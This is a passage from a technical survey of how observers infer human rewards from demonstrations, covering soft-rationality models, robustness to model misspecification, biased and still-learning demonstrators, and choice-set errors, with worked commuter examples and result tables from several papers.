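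Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, with simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train a language model, Mistral-7B. On held-out questions, Mistral-7B chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed $\beta$. Several fixed values gave almost the same result, as expected if changing a shared $\beta$ only rescales the reward, and random values did no better.

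The judge needs to assess the annotator's choice, not just the question. In a smaller test, lowering $\beta$ for every answer to a question likely to trigger a bias gave 9.4% accuracy, no better than a fixed $\beta$, while scoring only the chosen answer gave 54.6%. Lowering $\beta$ for every answer also discards the judgements of people who avoided the bias.

These annotators favour the wrong answer, whereas a low $\beta$ implies that they choose almost at random. In practice, $\beta$ works as a weight on the data. Horter and colleagues did not compare it with deleting the suspicious comparisons, which might work about as well. The gains also depend on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases where this was above 85%, the trained model beat the fixed-$\beta$ version by more than 80 percentage points. For the four where the judge did little better than chance, the gain was at most one point.

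## When the demonstrator is not softly rational

An observer who assumes the wrong kind of soft expert can infer the opposite of what the expert wants. In the two-route task at a temperature of 1, for example, an observer who mistook a soft-optimal expert for a Boltzmann-rational one inferred that the detour was better by 0.89, when the direct route was better by 0.5.

The reverse mistake can have the same effect. Suppose the expert is Boltzmann-rational and the four actions after the detour each give a reward of 2. The detour is better than the direct route by 1, and the expert takes it 73% of the time. An observer who assumes a soft-optimal expert attributes $\log 4$, or 1.39, of the detour's value to the number of options. The observer subtracts this from the advantage of 1 implied by the expert's choices and concludes that the direct route is better by 0.39.

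In either case, the observer could not tell from the log that the model is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any policy that gives every action positive probability is the softmax of some Q-function, and that some reward produces that Q-function. Both models therefore fit both experts perfectly, but with different rewards. To detect the error, the observer needs a restriction on the reward or data from a second environment.

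### Which mistakes each model tolerates

Real demonstrators differ measurably from all the standard expert models, according to work by Orsini and colleagues (2021) that Skalse and Abate cite. Skalse and Abate therefore ask which experts an observer can model wrongly without harm. Their observer knows the expert's policy exactly and finds a reward that explains it under the assumed model. A modeling mistake counts as harmless only if that reward is acceptable whatever the expert's true reward is. The table gives their answers for two standards of acceptability.

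| Assumed model | Experts for which the ranking of all policies comes out right | Experts for which the optimal policies come out right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | Soft-optimal experts at any temperature | No simple description |
| Boltzmann-rational | Boltzmann-rational experts at any temperature | Any expert that takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often |
| Optimal | None, not even optimal experts | Only experts that take exactly the optimal actions |

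The middle column follows from how changes to a reward affect a soft policy. Among the changes that preserve the reward's ranking of policies, only rescaling alters the soft policy, and it has the same effect as changing the temperature. So for the observer always to infer a correctly ranked reward, the expert must behave like the assumed model at some temperature. That temperature may depend on the expert's whole reward function but must be the same in every state, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who pays more attention to trains than to lunch.

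Departures from the Boltzmann-rational model do less harm when only the best policy matters, because the model always ranks the most frequent action as the best. If the demonstrator chooses the connecting route 73% of the time and otherwise picks at random between the direct train and the 90-minute bus, an observer who assumes a temperature of four minutes infers that both alternatives are 6.8 minutes worse. In fact, the direct train is four minutes worse and the bus is 44 minutes worse. The observer still correctly recommends the connecting route, but if that route closes, the observer will think the bus is as good as the train.

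This tolerance covers noise but not bias. A short-sighted person may choose a poor action most often, and so may someone who has taken the longer route to work every day for years. The tolerance doesn't cover soft-optimal experts either, as the two-route task shows.

The optimality model fails because it treats the actions the expert takes as exactly the optimal ones, so any deviation changes the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate conclude that the Boltzmann-rational model is substantially more robust than the optimality model, and that the soft-optimal model falls somewhere in between.

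### Mistakes about the environment

An observer can also have the right expert model but the wrong facts about the environment. Suppose the commuter takes the connecting route 73% of the time, and the observer knows the commuter cares only about journey time. The first train is late on 20% of mornings, but the observer may have the wrong figure. The table shows how much the commuter seems to value a minute saved, with the temperature set to 1.

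| Assumed share of late trains | Minutes saved by connecting | Inferred value of a minute | Squared error | Ranks all policies correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (true) | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | Yes |
| 21% | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 30% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | Yes |
| 50% | −5 | −0.20 | 0.20 | No, reverses the order |

A small mistake about how often trains are late does little harm here. Larger mistakes inflate the estimated value of a minute, which grows without limit as the assumed share of late trains approaches one third, where the two routes take equally long. Beyond that point, the commuter appears to prefer longer journeys.

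The same errors occur if the commuter is the one who is mistaken. If the train is late on 50% of mornings but the commuter believes it is late on only 20%, an observer who knows the true rate will infer the value in the last row.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that when the reward can be anything, however, even an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. For any such error, there is a case where the inferred reward is about 0.5 or more from the true one, on the distance described earlier, which runs from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards once we remove shaping, redistribution and scale.

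The theorem holds for every expert model that ignores next-state redistribution, including all three in the table of tolerated mistakes. The same bound applies to a wrong discount factor, for every model that ignores potential shaping, as long as actions can affect the next state. This is awkward in practice because published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, as Skalse and Abate note. They had already remarked in their 2023 paper that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

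The extreme cases come from the same rewards that make transfer unreliable. These rewards have large parts that cancel only under the right probabilities or discount factor. Here, however, the observer can be wrong even in the expert's own environment.

Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference, as we saw with a nearly indifferent expert. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen even if we consider only rewards of a fixed overall size, because almost all of a reward's size can consist of shaping, which has no effect on behaviour. For example, if a single state has two actions with rewards of 0.7076 and 0.7066, the overall size is about 1, but the two rewards differ by only 0.001.

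### Worst cases and typical cases

Two years earlier, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the mismatch between the assumed and real experts by the KL divergence between their policies, and the resulting error by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

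They also found a worst case in which, for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. Their example is a person who chooses a number between 0 and 1, with a parameter $\theta$ that sets which end of the range the person prefers. The person behaves as a softmax expert would, except that when $\theta$ is below 0.001 they are a billion times more likely than expected to pick numbers in a tiny interval around the demonstrated number. Suppose that number is 0.9 and the interval is $10^{-12}$ wide. The person's behaviour then differs from the model on fewer than one choice in a thousand, but the observer sees 0.9 and infers a preference for high numbers when the person prefers low ones.

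No real person has a quirk located exactly where the observer happens to look. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity, under which the log-probability of each action curves downwards by at least a fixed amount $c$ as the reward parameters change. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. If both the real and the assumed expert satisfy this condition, then on average over possible logs

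$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{real expert}\,\|\,\text{assumed expert}),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, and the divergence is an average over the states the real expert visits.

We can check this with the commuter example. If the observer thinks the train is late on 21% of mornings, the divergence is 0.00056. If we know that a minute is worth between 0 and 1, then $c$ is about 0.28 and the formula limits the error to about 0.06, compared with an actual error of 0.02.

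Hong and colleagues show that if a demonstrator has false beliefs about the transitions or uses the wrong discount factor, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake. However, the constants can be too large for this bound to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the bound is 200.

Their experiments support the optimistic interpretation. In three gridworlds, the observer had to infer the value of a goal that lay beyond lava and a less valuable waypoint. Every move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this chance and others were short-sighted, but the observer assumed a soft-optimal expert with correct beliefs. The error in the inferred value grew gradually with the bias. They found the same pattern in a lunar landing game with demonstrators who misjudged the lander's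 engines or had not finished training.

They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team trained a policy to imitate these people, then gave the observer a series of models ranging from near-optimal play to that policy. The closer the model was to the human policy, the more accurately the observer inferred the location of the landing pad. This is encouraging, but the series ends with a perfect model by construction, so the test shows only that the intermediate models don't cause severe errors in inference. Combining ten people's landings into one policy may also have averaged out their individual quirks.

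### Why the two analyses disagree

The two groups measure error differently, and the commuter's table shows a weakness in each measure. The row for 30% has a larger squared error than the row for 50%, even though the 30% row ranks the policies perfectly and the 50% row reverses the ranking. Skalse and Abate criticise squared distance for this reason. Doubling a reward can put it far from the original without changing which policies are best, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

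Their own distance avoids this problem by ignoring scale, but it then treats trivial mistakes as total failures. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same action are at the maximum distance from each other, even if acting on the wrong one loses almost no reward. Measuring how much reward an error would lose requires both the direction of the reward and its size.

More of the disagreement comes from the rewards that each group allows. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, and they set ambiguity aside. Their log-concavity condition also excludes it. If the reward can include potential shaping, it can change in some directions without changing the policy. The log-probabilities are flat in those directions, so $c$ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. In all their experiments, the observer had to infer only a single number.

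Skalse and Abate allow any reward, including those with the large cancelling parts that cause trouble. They acknowledge that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. The two sets of theorems are therefore compatible. Small modelling errors are manageable for an observer who already knows most of the reward's structure and has only a few numbers left to find, but they can be disastrous for an observer who starts without that knowledge. Someone trying to find out what a person values is closer to the second observer's position.

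### Biases that reveal more than rationality

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated biased people by changing one part of value iteration at a time. They found that a biased demonstrator is often no harder to learn from than an unbiased one if the observer knows the bias.

| Bias | Change to value iteration |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice | Replace the maximum by an average of action values with softmax weights |
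| Misjudged control | Raise every transition probability to a power $n$ and rescale |
| Optimism or pessimism | Give good outcomes more or less probability than they really have |
| Loss aversion | Compress large rewards and give losses extra weight |
| Attention to peaks | Value a path by its largest reward instead of its total |
| Short-sightedness | Lower the discount factor, or plan only a few steps ahead |
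| Hyperbolic discounting | Discount the near future steeply and the distant future gently |

The first row is neither of the soft models we have used. This person anticipates their own mistakes but gets no entropy bonus.

The experiment used 20 random tasks, each with ten states and two actions, and 64 candidate rewards. An observer who knew the bias exactly watched sequences of up to 30 actions and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The score was the observer's log loss on the true reward, so lower was better. For every bias except loss aversion, some strength of the bias led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. With 30 actions, the best demonstrator was strongly optimistic. The next best misjudged its control over outcomes ($n=0.1$), believing they were largely beyond its influence.

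A driving simulation shows why this happens. A driver had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to infer which of four rewards the driver was pursuing. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two cars under all four rewards. The observer's log loss was 1.383, almost exactly that of a random guess ($\log 4 \approx 1.386$). When the driver planned only three steps ahead and its reward strongly favored speed, it left the road to overtake. The loss then fell to 0.690, about what it would be if the observer had narrowed the four rewards to two. The observer learned more from the driver's worse choices for the same reason that it can learn more from a softmax expert than from an optimal one.

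These gains require the observer to model the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that assumed noisy choice with an inverse temperature of 10, whatever the real bias was. This assumption did far more harm than any correctly modelled bias did, and could leave the observer worse off than if it had ignored the demonstrations.

Ignoring the data can be better than interpreting it with the wrong model. Suppose a nearby prize is worth 1 and a distant one is worth either 4 or 0, with equal probability. A short-sighted person doesn't see the distant prize and always takes the nearby one. An observer who knows this learns nothing about the distant prize from the person's choice, so their log loss stays at $\log 2$, or about 0.69. An observer who assumes the person's choice follows a softmax with an inverse temperature of 10 becomes almost certain that the distant prize is worth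 nothing. Their log loss is about 30 if the prize is worth 4 and close to 0 if it is worth nothing, for an average of about 15.

The observer could avoid most of this harm even with an imperfect model of the demonstrator. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often gave better results than assuming noisy choice, and so did mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for the other. The fixed inverse temperature may also have caused some of the harm, since Ghosal and colleagues later found that fitting it to the data partly made up for short-sightedness.

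### Options the demonstrator never considered

Even a perfectly rational choice is misleading if the observer is wrong about the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper one. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

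What an observer infers about a commuter's preferences depends heavily on which options the observer assumes the commuter considered. Suppose a commuter for whom a minute is worth 0.25 has never heard of the connecting route, and so chooses between the 50-minute direct train and the 90-minute bus. They take the train almost every time. An observer who assumes the commuter considered all three routes infers that a minute is worth 0.05, which has the right sign but is much too small. If the observer instead assumes the options were the connecting route and the direct train, the commuter always seems to pick the slower one, and the observer infers a strong liking for long journeys.

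Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mismatch in four gridworlds with patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best path from their own set of options, and a robot inferred the reward from this choice. For each kind of mismatch, the table gives the average reward over 24 trials that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

| Does the person consider the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Average loss |
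|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't consider | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't consider | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mismatches made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set, as with the commuter who seems to like long journeys.

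The first two rows show the same case with the person's and robot's sets swapped, and Freedman and colleagues prove that such losses cancel on average. Their proof assumes that the person would make the same choice from either set, and that each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. Any harmful mismatch then has an equally likely counterpart that helps by the same amount. The average is over random pairs of sets, so the losses may not cancel for a robot that makes the same mistake every day.

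They suggest that robots should assume too many options rather than too few. The commuter example supports this advice, but the fourth row shows that the advice isn't a complete solution. In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as a stopping place. This excluded one path that avoided the lava entirely, which caused the robot to lose 0.67.

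### Learning the bias from data

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a demonstrator's reward from their way of planning. This is a problem for learning the two together, an obvious approach given that we can't list every human bias in advance. Their paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy for such ambiguity, doesn't work here.

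If someone chooses the connecting route every morning, one explanation pairs a planner that always outputs "connecting" with a reward of zero. Another uses a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. A third uses a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed. A short program can build each explanation from the policy, so all three are about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be.

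A believable account of the person is longer because it has to include what they value and how strong each of their biases is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, where irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and ask why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that such details make the believable explanation more complex than the degenerate ones, but present this as a conjecture. They do prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. Preferring simpler explanations therefore can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal competently from someone who pursues the opposite goal and always gets it wrong. The proofs assume that a few basic operations are short in the chosen programming language, which seems reasonable.

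They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational. Soft rationality is one such assumption. People evidently share other normative assumptions, since they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two weaker assumptions: that the observer already knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks, and that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In both cases they also assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in every task.

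The researchers represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. Training can adjust the network to fit the demonstrator's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward. When the rewards for some grids were known, the researchers trained the planner on 7,000 of these grids and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. When no rewards were known, they first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

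The 12 simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, five biased ones, and a noisy version of each. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned when it planned with the inferred rewards.

| Planner the observer uses | Average of all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
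| Network learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network learned without known rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| The same, with a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact soft value iteration | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Both learned planners did better on average than either fixed assumption. But Shah and colleagues conclude that this gain is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network, citing the 98.1% in the last row. That comparison uses a demonstrator with no bias and no noise. The exact planner also did well on the other five noise-free demonstrators, but it did much worse on most of the noisy ones, and its overall average is below both learned planners' averages. The results therefore support learning the planner more than the paper's summary suggests, at least when demonstrators are noisy and the observer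 doesn't know how noisy.

The fifth row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without the near-optimal start, the method inferred almost useless rewards, yet it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions in grids with the same rewards but new walls, more than any other method. A researcher who chose the method that best predicted behaviour would have picked the one that learned least about the reward.

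All of these demonstrators were simulated, and the method needed thousands of demonstrations from a planner that never changed. People probably have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Known rewards are also hard to obtain, since a researcher who assigns someone a goal can't be sure the person will adopt it.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Many demonstrators improve while the observer is watching. Someone new to a city has to learn how long each route takes, and a viewer may try several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, May 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's actions without seeing the rewards they receive.

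They first assume only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the person's average loss of reward per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then do almost as well as the learner by giving a reward of 1 to the learner's latest action and 0 to the others. Planning with this reward copies the learner one step late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most 1.

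In general, the observer can't learn anything more. Suppose the learner always takes the first of three actions. It has no regret whether the rewards are 1, 0 and 0 or all one third. The observer can't tell these cases apart however long it watches, so the error in its estimated rewards never shrinks. As with an optimal expert, it learns which action is best but not how the others compare.

The second assumption is that the learner chooses by a softmax over its current estimates, and that these estimates approach the true values. The observer can then estimate advantages from the action frequencies over the whole log, as if the learner had never changed. Suppose a new commuter chooses evenly between the two routes for 20 mornings and then takes the connecting route 73% of the time. If the temperature and the true advantage are both four minutes, the observer estimates an advantage of 3.1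 minutes after 100 mornings and 3.9 after 1,000, because the early mornings bias the estimate less as the log grows.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for tasks with one state, and a similar one for Q-values in tasks with several states. If the learner's total error over $T$ choices grows like $\sqrt T$, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the observer's average error per choice shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt T$. The bound divides by the probability of the rarest action, which for the three-action expert is 0.09 at an inverse temperature of 1 and about two in a billion at 10. The guarantee is therefore useless for learners who become very good at the task. It is still a conjecture that the observer can also match the learner's eventual softmax policy at a similar rate.

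Both assumptions require the learner to get things right eventually, but people often stop exploring too soon. A commuter who tries the connecting route once, on a morning when the train is late, may take the direct train for years. This commuter incurs regret, and their estimate of the connecting route never improves. To an observer who sees only their choices, they seem to prefer the direct train.
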